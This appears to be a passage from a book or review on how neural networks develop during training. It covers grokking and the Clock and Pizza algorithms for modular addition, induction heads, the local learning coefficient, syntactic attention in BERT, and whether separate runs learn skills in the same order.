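The three stages meet most criteria for a stage. They are visible in both the outputs and the weights, and they recur in four more runs with different seeds. Intervening on weight decay also changes them. Without it, the network never grokked and its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. With less than usual, grokking took longer.

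The delay disappears under other conditions, however. When networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs, the training and test losses fell together. Networks trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and those trained on 10% or 20% did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. Modulo 401, networks trained on 30% of the pairs generalised immediately, perhaps because 30% is far more examples at that modulus. Modulo 53, networks needed five times the usual weight decay to generalise at all.

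Nanda and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Memorisation becomes more complex with every additional training pair, while the circuit's complexity stays the same. Memorisation is therefore simpler when there are very few pairs, and the circuit is preferable from the beginning when there are many. Grokking occurs in between, when the circuit is slightly better in the long run but slower to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits a related account, by Varma and colleagues (2023), with successfully predicting "ungrokking", in which a network that had generalised goes back to memorising.

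Grokking also depends on the size of the starting weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, found that the training loss, plotted against the overall size of the weights, usually looks like an L, while the test loss looks like a U. A network with large weights can therefore fit the training data and still have a high test loss. They used this finding to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on rule-based data. The delay here comes from weights that are too large, unlike the plateau in linear networks, which comes from weights close to zero.

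The number of stages also depends partly on how one counts them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, during which weight decay removes noise and sharpens the frequencies. It likens this sequence to Tian's (2025) framework, whose three stages are lazy learning, independent feature learning and interactive feature learning. Both accounts have three stages, like that of Nanda and colleagues, but they define the stages by different criteria, so the matching number is weak evidence that the boundaries would coincide.

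### What changes with the seed

Nanda and colleagues repeated the main run with four other seeds. All the networks used the trigonometric algorithm, but with different frequencies.

| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

All five networks had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400. They went through the stages in the same order, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between networks.

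The choice of frequencies looks arbitrary because, apart from which pairs happen to be in the training set, the task gives no reason to prefer one frequency over another. If every number is multiplied by 2 modulo 7, addition still works, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), but a wave of frequency 1 becomes a wave of frequency 2. For any prime modulus, a suitable multiplier turns any frequency into any other. Small differences in the starting weights can therefore determine which frequencies the network uses, much as they determine the order in which a linear network learns equally strong patterns.

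McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried a modulus that is not prime, 66, for which the frequencies are no longer equivalent. At frequency 11, for example, numbers with the same remainder modulo 6 fall on the same point of the circle. Every architecture they tested favoured frequencies that group numbers exactly in this way. The seed seems to have the most influence when the task does not favour particular frequencies.

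### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks can differ in their algorithm as well as their frequencies. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, using 80% of the pairs. The trigonometric algorithm, which they called the Clock, has to multiply numbers derived from the two inputs. Attention can do this because it multiplies the information it carries by weights that depend on the inputs. They also trained a transformer with constant attention, which can only add the two inputs before they reach the hidden layer. They found that it used a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

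The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between two numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 3 add up to 4, as do 0 and 4, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 2. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4 on the dial, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8, so the network can work out the sum from the line. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum.

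The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The additional factor makes the Pizza's score smaller when a and b are far apart on the circle. The Pizza needs an absolute value, which ReLU units can easily compute, instead of a multiplication. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. One circle gave an accuracy of 32.8%, and three gave 91.4%. Several circles help because two numbers nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

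To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues used two measures. Gradient symmetricity measures how similar, on average, the effects of small changes to the first and second inputs are on the output. The effects are the same in the Pizza but generally differ in the Clock. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies among all pairs. It is low if the score depends heavily on that difference, as in the Pizza. The constant-attention network had a symmetricity of 99.4% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, compared with 33.4% and 0.85 for the standard transformer.

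They then mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions, from constant (0) to standard (1). Networks with a low proportion of standard attention mostly used the Pizza, and those with a high proportion mostly used the Clock. Wider networks needed a higher proportion of standard attention to reach the Clock. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the growing capacity of the linear layers, which favour the Pizza. Architecture did not completely determine the algorithm, however, because they also found a Pizza, after several tries, at a width of 1,024 with standard attention.

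Zhong and colleagues report sharp transitions between the Clock and the Pizza, but also networks that fall between the two and may use both methods. They compared only networks whose number representations formed nearly perfect circles, which was true of 34% of the one-layer transformers and about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. In some of the others, the numbers formed lines or three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left these for later study, so the Clock and the Pizza do not account for most of the successful runs.

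A Pizza-like pattern also appeared early in one training run with standard attention, then gradually disappeared. A single run can't show how common this is, but if it is common, some differences between finished networks could reflect how far each has moved from one method to the other.

### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues see all these solutions as versions of one abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, under which a number's remainders for small moduli determine its remainder for their product. For example, if a number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, its remainder modulo 91 is 10. Each small remainder limits the answer to a group of candidates, and only 10 is in both groups.

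A prime modulus has no such exact groups, but waves provide approximate ones. In the modulo 7 example, where the right answer is 2, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives positive scores to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. It describes both networks that multiply their inputs and networks that average them.

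They tested it on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In many configurations, they could replace the hidden units' inputs with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. They also derived how many frequencies a network needs if it picks them at random:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With m frequencies and modulus n, the right answer's score exceeds every other answer's by more than a fraction δ of the right answer's score, with probability at least ρ. For n = 113, δ = 10% and ρ = 1/2, the formula gives four frequencies, and for a modulus ten times larger it gives six. In the paper's experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

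This is good evidence that waves are common to many solutions, but the abstract algorithm rules out very little. McCracken and colleagues say in their proof that all sinusoidal functions satisfy their theorem about approximate groups, so a network whose units respond in waves fits the description almost automatically. They also accept that circuits as different as the Clock and the Pizza can carry out the same abstract algorithm, so their result does not contradict Zhong and colleagues on the circuits. Not all networks use only a few frequencies, either. One-layer networks without trainable number representations learned all of them, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

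In a second reply, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and argue that the Clock does not arise naturally at all. They trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each hidden unit most. With either constant or standard attention, most units responded most strongly when the two inputs were nearly equal, a pattern Zhong and colleagues had associated with the Pizza. On a scale where zero means identical distributions, the two kinds of transformer were 0.02 apart, and each was about 0.1 from a network that simply adds the inputs' representations. The same pattern appeared in a Clock network they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues.

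These results seriously weaken the claim that the two kinds of attention lead to unrelated circuits, but they do not show that the networks are identical. The 0.02 refers to the hidden layer, while gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance describe how the final scores behave, and networks with similar hidden layers can still differ in their scores. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained their networks differently, using 90% of the pairs and other weight-decay settings.

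Part of the disagreement with Nanda and colleagues may have a similar cause. They fitted products of waves to the hidden units' outputs, after the ReLU, whereas McCracken and colleagues fitted sums of waves to the inputs to the ReLU. A ReLU can turn a sum of waves into something that contains products, so both descriptions can fit the same unit.

Both sides agree that it matters how a network receives its inputs. Zhong and colleagues got radically different results when they placed the two representations side by side instead of adding them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with side-by-side representations form a torus (the surface of a ring) in the hidden layer, while networks that add them form a disc. They still count this as support for universality, the hypothesis that similar networks learn similar solutions, because the disc is a projection of the torus.

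How much runs vary therefore depends on what one compares:

| Level of description | What varies |
|---|---|
| Key frequencies | differ between seeds |
| Number of frequencies | three to five in the five runs modulo 113; more in some architectures |
| Shape in the hidden layer | disc or torus, mainly depending on how the inputs are combined |
| Effect of a − b on the scores | depends on attention and width, sometimes on the run |
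| Abstract algorithm | shared by the networks that McCracken and colleagues tested |
| Answers | identical in all networks with perfect accuracy |

Networks are guaranteed to agree at the bottom of the table, while chance alone can make them differ at the top. Researchers can test a claim that networks learn the same solution only if they specify the level of comparison and what would count as a different solution at that level.

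The level also determines which measurements carry over to a new run. The restricted loss for frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 tracks progress in the main run but would miss the circuit that formed with seed 2, which uses none of those frequencies. The largest excluded loss over all 56 frequencies can be applied to both runs.

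## The stages of a small language model

A network can learn modular addition in two main ways, by memorising the answers or by computing them. Predicting text has many partial solutions, each of which lowers the loss somewhat, and a small language model learns several of them in turn. One of these, the induction head, is simple enough that researchers have been able to study how its parts come together during training.

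### From uniform guesses to short sequences

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed the training of a language model with about 3 million weights from its random start. The model had two attention-only layers and trained on part of the Pile. Its vocabulary had 5,000 tokens, so a model that gave each token the same probability would have a loss of ln 5,000, or about 8.5.

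The simplest improvement is to learn how often each token occurs, which requires no information about the text so far. If one token in twenty is "the", a model that always gives "the" a probability of 0.05 has a loss of only 3.0 when it occurs. The next improvement is to learn bigrams, which are pairs of tokens that occur one after the other. For example, "York" is far more likely than usual after "New".

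Hoogland and colleagues measured this second improvement by comparing the model's predictions with the frequencies of pairs in the training data. The predictions came closest around step 900, when their loss against those frequencies was 0.3 above the lowest possible value. They then moved away again, as expected once a model uses more of the text than the last token. If there was a stage in which the model had learned only word frequencies, it fell within these 900 steps, and the researchers report no boundary there.

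Between steps 900 and 6,500, the model became much better at common sequences of three and four tokens. It also began to use the positional embedding, learned vectors that mark each token's position in the text. Removing this embedding made no difference before step 900 and raised the loss afterwards. Because the vocabulary is so small, many common words take several tokens ("Linux" is split into L, in and ux), so a good part of this stage was learning to complete words.

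*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) also reports that transformers trained on natural language learn simpler interactions between tokens before more complex ones. An interaction among three tokens is a regularity that no pair of them shows alone.

Models learn some grammatical endings very early in training. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues compared the probabilities that Pythia checkpoints give to right and wrong word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". These probabilities began to change by about 100 million tokens, or roughly step 50. The preference for the right form levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, when it was about 30 to 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The vectors that represent words started to approach their final directions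 only well after 1 billion tokens, and settled after 100 billion.

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models master word forms before meanings. But they measured forms by the model's predictions and meanings by how close a vector is to its final state. A vector can carry usable meaning long before it stops changing. They also wrote the test sentences by hand and don't claim to cover word forms comprehensively.

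### How an induction head works

Common pairs and sequences of tokens are similar across texts. A name that occurs in only one text is not one of these common patterns, so a model can predict it only from what came earlier in that text.

Suppose a text mentions "Marta Kowalski" and, two hundred words later, "Marta" again. For simplicity, assume each word is one token. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one before it and copies information about the earlier token forward. The position of "Kowalski" then holds information about both "Kowalski" and the token before it, "Marta".

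In the second layer, the induction head compares a vector computed from the current token, called the query, with a vector for each earlier position, called a key. The keys contain what the previous-token head wrote. At the second "Marta", the best match is therefore the position of "Kowalski", which came right after the first "Marta". The head attends to that position and copies the token's identity to the output, which raises the probability that "Kowalski" comes next.

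An ordinary transformer with one layer cannot do this, because the second head uses the first head's output. The rule works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore used repeated sequences of random tokens to identify these heads. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and makes that following token more likely to be predicted next.

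### The in-context learning score

In-context learning often means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any improvement in prediction as a text gets longer. They measure it as

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

averaged over many texts. A score of −0.4 means that the right token gets about 1.5 times as high a probability at position 500 as at position 50, taking a geometric average. The choice of positions was somewhat arbitrary, but Olsson and colleagues report that other positions lead to the same conclusion.

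The size of the score was below 0.15 until a model had processed about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of many sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also had a small bump in this window, the only point in training where the loss began to fall faster. The one-layer model had no bump, no induction heads and very little in-context learning. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with the transition.

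Predictions of individual tokens changed as one would expect if the models were copying from earlier text. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that induction no longer required two layers. In a "smeared key" model, each head mixes the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

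new keyⱼ = σ(α) keyⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) keyⱼ₋₁

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. With this change, one-layer models also acquired in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier. Disabling the induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning.

The case is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not disable any heads in their full-scale models, and they had as few as 15 checkpoints for large models, so changes that happened at different times could seem simultaneous. They also point out that another development, such as learning to pass information from one layer to the next, might produce both the heads and the improvement. The causal evidence that *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites for induction heads also comes from attention-only models.

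The model keeps changing after the score becomes constant. The loss at the 50th token continues to fall, so the loss at the 500th must fall by the same amount to keep the gap constant, and other mechanisms may be responsible for that.

### The same period in Pythia

At Pythia's batch size, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens corresponds to steps 1,200 to 2,400. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found that the Pythia models' ability to tell word senses apart shifted sharply at steps 1,000 and 2,000. They took pairs of sentences with the same ambiguous noun and measured the distance between the model's two representations of it. People had rated how closely the two meanings were related, and Rivière and Trott calculated how much of the variation in those ratings the distance explained. The smallest model, with 14 million weights, ended at 15% and was close to that by step 2,000. The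 model with 410 million weights ended at 52%, and larger models generally kept improving well after step 2,000.

Checkpoints in this period are at least 1,000 steps apart, and Rivière and Trott used only 20 per run for most models, with none between steps 2,000 and 5,000. For the smallest model, they used all 154 and found that a linear fit to the logarithm of the training step explained about 85% of the variance in performance over training. The sharp shifts therefore occur within a trend that is fairly steady on a logarithmic scale.

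In the original sentences, the word that settles the meaning always comes directly before the noun, as in "marinated lamb", so an ordinary previous-token head would attend to it. This may explain the overlap with the induction window. When Rivière and Trott inserted "kind of" between the two words, or used a verb to settle the meaning, the heads in the smallest model were only partly robust, while several heads in the 410-million-parameter model were much more robust. In the smallest model, some of the heads' apparent sensitivity to word senses may therefore be attention to nearby words. Rivière and Trott reproduced the smallest model's course of development across all its seeds, so it is not peculiar to one run.

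### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

The induction head depends on the previous-token head in the finished circuit, but the previous-token head may not have to form first, and waiting for it may not cause the delay. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* using a method they call clamping, in which they supplied parts of the circuit ready-made from the start of training and let the network learn the rest.

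The task used images instead of text. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image showing one of those characters again. The network had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could not memorise them. Guessing among the five possible labels would give 20% accuracy. The network soon reached 50% by learning to pick one of the two labels in the sequence. It stayed there until induction heads formed, when accuracy rose to 99.99%.

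Gopalani and Hu (2025) found in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* that shallow transformers trained on algorithmic tasks often develop an interpretable partial solution during a loss plateau. During this period, the models also tend to produce repetitive outputs, and their internal vectors for different tokens become nearly parallel.

Singh and colleagues used a version of the two-weight network with three factors, a, b and c. If all three have to grow, the loss shows the same plateau and drop. Fixing c at its final value speeds up learning, but the drop is still abrupt. Fixing both b and c produces a smooth exponential curve. A smooth curve therefore indicates that only one part remains to be learned.

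They applied this test to a network with one active head in the second layer:

| Supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a transition of about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Still abrupt, with a similar shape |
| The whole previous-token head | Still abrupt, but in about 75,000 steps |
| Everything except copying the label | Smooth |
| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a transition of about 50,000 steps |
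| The previous-token head and copying | Close to smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy. The abrupt transition still occurs when the previous-token head is present from the beginning, so the lack of that head cannot be the only cause. These results do not show that any of the three parts must come first.

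The results also fit those for smeared keys. A smeared key supplies nearly everything that the previous-token head contributes, so it should make the transition happen earlier, as Olsson and colleagues found. A network given only the attention pattern still has to learn how to pass on and use the information.

The data determines which part delays the others. When Singh and colleagues used more kinds of characters, matching took longer to learn but copying did not. When they used more labels, copying became much harder to learn, while matching took no longer. Both changes delayed the transition in the full network, so a delay can come from difficulty with either matching or copying.

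The network also formed more induction heads than it needed. Disabling the strongest one reduced accuracy by about 1 percentage point because the others compensated, but with the others disabled, that head alone reached 98% accuracy. Disabling one head at a time can therefore make an important head look unimportant. When Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head throughout training, the network learned the task whichever head they kept, at different times but always later than the full network.

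### The local learning coefficient

Unlike the measures described so far, the local learning coefficient does not require a researcher to know what to look for. It estimates how degenerate the loss surface is around the current weights, meaning how many ways the weights can change with little or no effect on the loss.

Consider a single weight w that has its best value at zero. If the loss is w², all values between −√ε and √ε keep the loss below ε. If the loss is w⁴, the range is from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4). When ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first range shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second only by a factor of 10. In general, the volume V of weights with a loss within ε of the minimum behaves, for small ε, like

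V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It is ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴, and a weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to it. The number m is a second geometric quantity, which equals 1 in these examples. In the two-weight network, all pairs a and b whose product is s give the same loss, so one direction is flat and λ is ½ instead of 1. A low λ means high degeneracy, and λ can serve as a measure of the solution's complexity. It does not measure curvature, since 100w² has the same coefficient as w².

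Nobody can calculate this volume for a whole transformer. Hoogland and colleagues instead start at the current weights w* and take many small steps that follow the gradient downhill, with random noise added and a force that pulls the weights back towards w*. From the losses ℓ along the way, they calculate

λ̂ = nβ (average of ℓ(w) − ℓ(w*))

Here n is the number of training examples, and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low losses. We can see why this works by ignoring the pull towards w*. For a loss of w², the sampled values then follow a bell curve and their average loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is ½. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is ¼. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to 100/ln 100, or about 21.7. If the loss at the sampled weights is on average 0.5 higher than at w*, the estimate is about 10.9.

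The definition assumes that w* is a local minimum, but weights partway through training usually are not at one. The sampling could then find lower losses, which could make the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates by using a strong enough pull towards w*, but they say it is an open problem why this works.

### From plateaus to stages

Hoogland and colleagues place the boundaries between stages at plateaus in the local learning coefficient, whereas a plateau in a loss curve usually lies inside a stage. They smooth the coefficient's curve, calculate its slope against the logarithm of training time, and mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero or reaches a low point close enough to zero. The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the tolerance for "close enough", but the procedure needs no judgement beyond choosing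 these.

The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. Under certain conditions, Bayesian inference from n examples prefers the solution with the smallest value of approximately

n × loss + λ ln n

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 20. Bayesian inference favors the simpler one until n reaches about 9,100, and the more accurate one after that. This is only an analogy for gradient descent, which is not Bayesian inference, but it suggests that a change of solution should show up as a change in λ.

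Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to two settings. One was the small language model. The other was a transformer with about 50,000 weights that had to infer a hidden linear rule from examples. Each sequence contained inputs x and outputs y that followed a new random rule with some noise, and the network had to predict each y from the examples before it. In both settings, the method found five stages:

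| Stage | Steps | Changes that the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Learns word pairs |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Uses position; learns common short sequences |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads start to form |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form; in-context learning score drops |
| Language 5 | after 17,000 | None |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples, which is zero |
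| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights near the output shrink to zero |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
| Regression 5 | after 320,000 | None |

Four of the five stages in each setting thus match a change in behaviour or structure, though some match more loosely than others. Attention to the previous token rises throughout the third and fourth language stages, so the boundary between them does not cleanly separate the formation of the two kinds of head. In the second stage, the heads that later form the circuit begin to read from and write to the same part of the network's internal vectors, before any sign of the circuit appears in their attention or in the output. The second regression stage lasts 39,000 steps,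 long enough that it would probably contain some notable change wherever one drew the boundaries.

With five seeds in each setting, the method found the first four language stages and all five regression stages every time, and the regression runs varied very little. In three of the five language runs, the last stage split into two further stages, but the estimates are noisy that late in training. The interpretations in the table are based mainly on one run per setting. Standard measures of curvature detected only one of the four boundaries that the method found in the regression setting.

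Despite the paper's title, Hoogland and colleagues describe the evidence for a link between degeneracy and development as preliminary, and they leave it to future work to show that one causes the other. The coefficient falls in the third language stage and in the third and fourth regression stages, which suggests that the network becomes simpler. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics do not predict such a fall, because there each new stage adds complexity. In the regression network, weights that shrink to zero may explain part of the fall. In the language model the cause is unknown, although an interaction between heads may be involved.

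Hoogland and colleagues also compare the order of their language model's stages with the differences between finished models of different depths. According to Olsson and colleagues, a model without attention layers learns word pairs, a one-layer model adds three-token patterns with a gap, and a two-layer model forms induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model went through a similar sequence during a single training run.

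### Solutions that give way to others

A network can also learn a solution that generalises well and later lose it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the same kind of regression task but drew each transformer's hidden rules from a fixed list of between 1 and 32,768 rules. For comparison, they also trained on an unlimited supply of rules.

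Such a network can solve the task in two ways. It can use ridge regression, which fits a rule to the examples in the sequence with a slight preference for small coefficients, and works for any rule. It can also compare the examples with every rule on the list and average those rules, giving more weight to the ones that fit better. The second method predicts more accurately than ridge regression for rules on the list, but less accurately for new ones.

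Networks trained with a list of intermediate length first moved towards ridge regression and then switched to using the memorised list. Their loss on new rules fell and later rose. This reverses the usual order in grokking, where memorisation comes first.

Carroll and colleagues explain the switch by a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training, as in the formula above. For a long list, ridge regression is almost as accurate as memorisation and much simpler, so training favours it at first. Later, the small difference in accuracy counts for more, and the model shifts towards memorisation. They estimated both solutions' complexity with the local learning coefficient and report that the estimates support this explanation. Neither simplicity nor accuracy alone would explain both why the general solution appears and why it later fades.

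The study therefore gives one reason why networks change solutions even when the data and training procedure stay the same. It also shows that a test at the end of training can miss a capability the network had earlier. These networks move to a more complex solution, so the study does not explain the falling coefficient.

### Syntax in BERT, with and without the first step

The strongest test of whether one stage depends on another is to prevent the earlier one. Chen and colleagues did this in BERT by penalizing syntactic attention, which normally forms just before grammatical ability jumps.

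They measured the attention structure by taking, for each grammatical relation, the head that tracks it best. The score is the proportion of words for which such a head picks out the word that they depend on. With the penalty, the loss is

L = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

Here λ is just a constant that sets the strength of the penalty, not the learning coefficient. A negative λ turns the penalty into a reward. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

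| Syntactic attention | Loss | Language understanding (GLUE) | Grammar (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Grammatical ability seems to depend on the attention structure in particular. Suppressing the structure throughout training lowered the grammar score, but it also made the model worse in general. The rewarded model had an even worse loss and language understanding score, yet its grammar score was as good as the ordinary model's. This suggests that general decline alone does not explain the suppressed model's lower grammar score.

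Grammatical ability depends only partly on the structure. Chance on the grammar test is 0.5, so the suppressed model still learned a good deal of grammar by other means. Strengthening the structure also did not always improve grammatical ability. In the rewarded model, the grammar score started rising before the structure had finished forming, which suggests that the structure only has to reach some threshold. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between the strength of the structure and grammatical ability across the 25 finished MultiBERTs models. That would be expected if all 25 had passed the threshold, but someone who looked only at finished models would have concluded that structure and ability were unrelated.

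The effect also depended on when the suppression ended. With the structure suppressed, the loss had a different, early break at about 6,000 steps, apparently because the model had found another strategy. When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty well before that point, the structure still formed, and after a brief suppression it formed sooner and more strongly than usual. When they lifted it after the break, syntactic attention did not show its sudden rise. Lifting it during the break produced the worst model on every measure.

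The small advantage from 3,000 steps of suppression was no longer significant after longer training. The missing syntactic stage after a late release is harder to explain as a temporary disturbance, because the model still did not go through that stage after the penalty was removed. In these experiments, a model could go through either the early break or the syntactic one, but not the early break followed by the syntactic one.

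## Whether skills are learned in the same order

Two runs can learn the same skills at different times but in the same order. As with staircase functions, skills that build on each other should keep their order from run to run, while independent skills of similar difficulty can change order.

Researchers usually express the agreement between two runs as a rank correlation. They rank the skills in each run from first learned to last and take the difference d between each skill's two ranks. For n skills without ties, the correlation is

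ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation between two learning orders is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With five skills, swapping two adjacent ones lowers it from 1 to 0.9.

### Repeated runs of the same network

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (*Let's Agree to Agree*, 2019) studied the order in which networks learn individual images. They trained 27 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, each with different starting weights and batches, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At each stage of training, they calculated what fraction of the copies classified each image correctly.

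If each copy classified about 60% of the images correctly and the copies learned independently, about 16 of the 27 would get a typical image right, and all 27 would get only one image in a million right. After the first few epochs, however, for most images either nearly all copies were right or nearly all were wrong. As training continued, images that nearly all copies had got wrong became ones that nearly all got right. The same happened with 20 copies of another network on a smaller image collection, and with 100 copies each of several small networks, including one that classified text.

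Hacohen and colleagues also split the training images at random and trained a separate group of networks on each part. The groups learned a common set of test images in almost exactly the same order, so the order does not depend on which examples a network sees, as long as they come from the same source.

On some artificial image sets, and on images with shuffled labels, networks still learned the data, but each in its own order. With shuffled labels, no image fits a general pattern better than another, so small differences between runs can determine which images they learn first. The order also depends on the learner. AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers, learned a standard image set in an order that correlated only weakly with that of the networks.

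*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that models' scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, were highly correlated over training, even between models with different architectures. Early on, the models behaved as if their predictions depended on which words had just occurred but not on the order of those words. Later they became more sensitive to word sequences and sentence structure.

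In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) tested the effect of the seed more directly. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2 on the same Wikipedia text, each with its own seed for the starting weights and the data order. Every 100 steps, they gave each copy 96 tests of whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct sentence of a pair. All 48 copies finished above chance on 64 of the tests. They counted a test as acquired once a copy reached 90% of its own final accuracy on it. The rank correlation between the copies' orders of acquisition averaged 0.743, higher than in any of 1,000 comparisons with shuffled ranks.

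Some of this agreement may come from the criterion, which counts a test as acquired once a copy reaches 90% of its final accuracy. Chance on these tests is 50%, so a copy that ends at 55% needs only 49.5% and can meet the criterion while it is still guessing. A copy that ends at 95% has to reach 85.5%. Copies with the same architecture and data probably do poorly on the same tests, so the criterion would place those tests early in every run, and shuffling the ranks does not rule this out.

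Copies may also pass tests in the same order while learning the underlying skills in different orders. Evanson and colleagues chose three tests to match three stages of grammar in children, and 46 of the 48 copies passed them in the children's order. If the order were random, about 8 would have done so. But the copies passed the third test only because a shortcut often gives the right answer. In "the cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose "is" by looking at "lady", the nearest noun. The copies did no better than chance on the third test's sentences where the nearest noun gives the wrong verb.

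### Learning curves for single tokens

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models with the GPT-2 architecture, each with different starting weights and a different data order. They measured each model's surprisal on one million tokens of unseen text at 222 checkpoints. For a typical token, the surprisal curve from one run was closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens.

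Chang and colleagues also calculated four features of each curve, including the token's age of acquisition, the point where a smoothed curve has fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. Correlations between runs ranged from 0.652 to 0.978, depending on the feature. Models learned frequent tokens earlier, and those tokens varied less between runs.

The criterion causes the same problem here. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, guessing gives a surprisal of about 15.6 bits. A token that eventually falls to 1 bit counts as acquired at 8.3 bits, but a token that never gets below 15 counts as acquired at 15.3 bits. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens that had very early ages of acquisition even though the four preceding words made them very unlikely. For 96% of them, the model never improved on chance by more than 5%.

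Other evidence for a shared order does not depend on this criterion. Some tokens' surprisal rose or fell suddenly at about the same point in all five runs. The runs saw the data in different random orders, so neither a particular batch nor a change in the kind of text can explain the shared timing. Chang and colleagues infer that the models had to reach a certain state before they could make the change, and so that some learning depends on earlier learning.

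Evanson and colleagues found little sign of such dependence in grammar. They divided their tests into early, middle and late groups, and scores on 95% of the tests in all three groups began to improve within the first 300 steps. Scores improved at different speeds across the groups, so the groups differed mainly in when learning finished. The two findings are compatible, because each grammar test averages over many sentences, and simple word statistics may help with some of them from the start. Chang and colleagues suggest that the dependencies may exist between finer-grained grammatical abilities or outside grammar.

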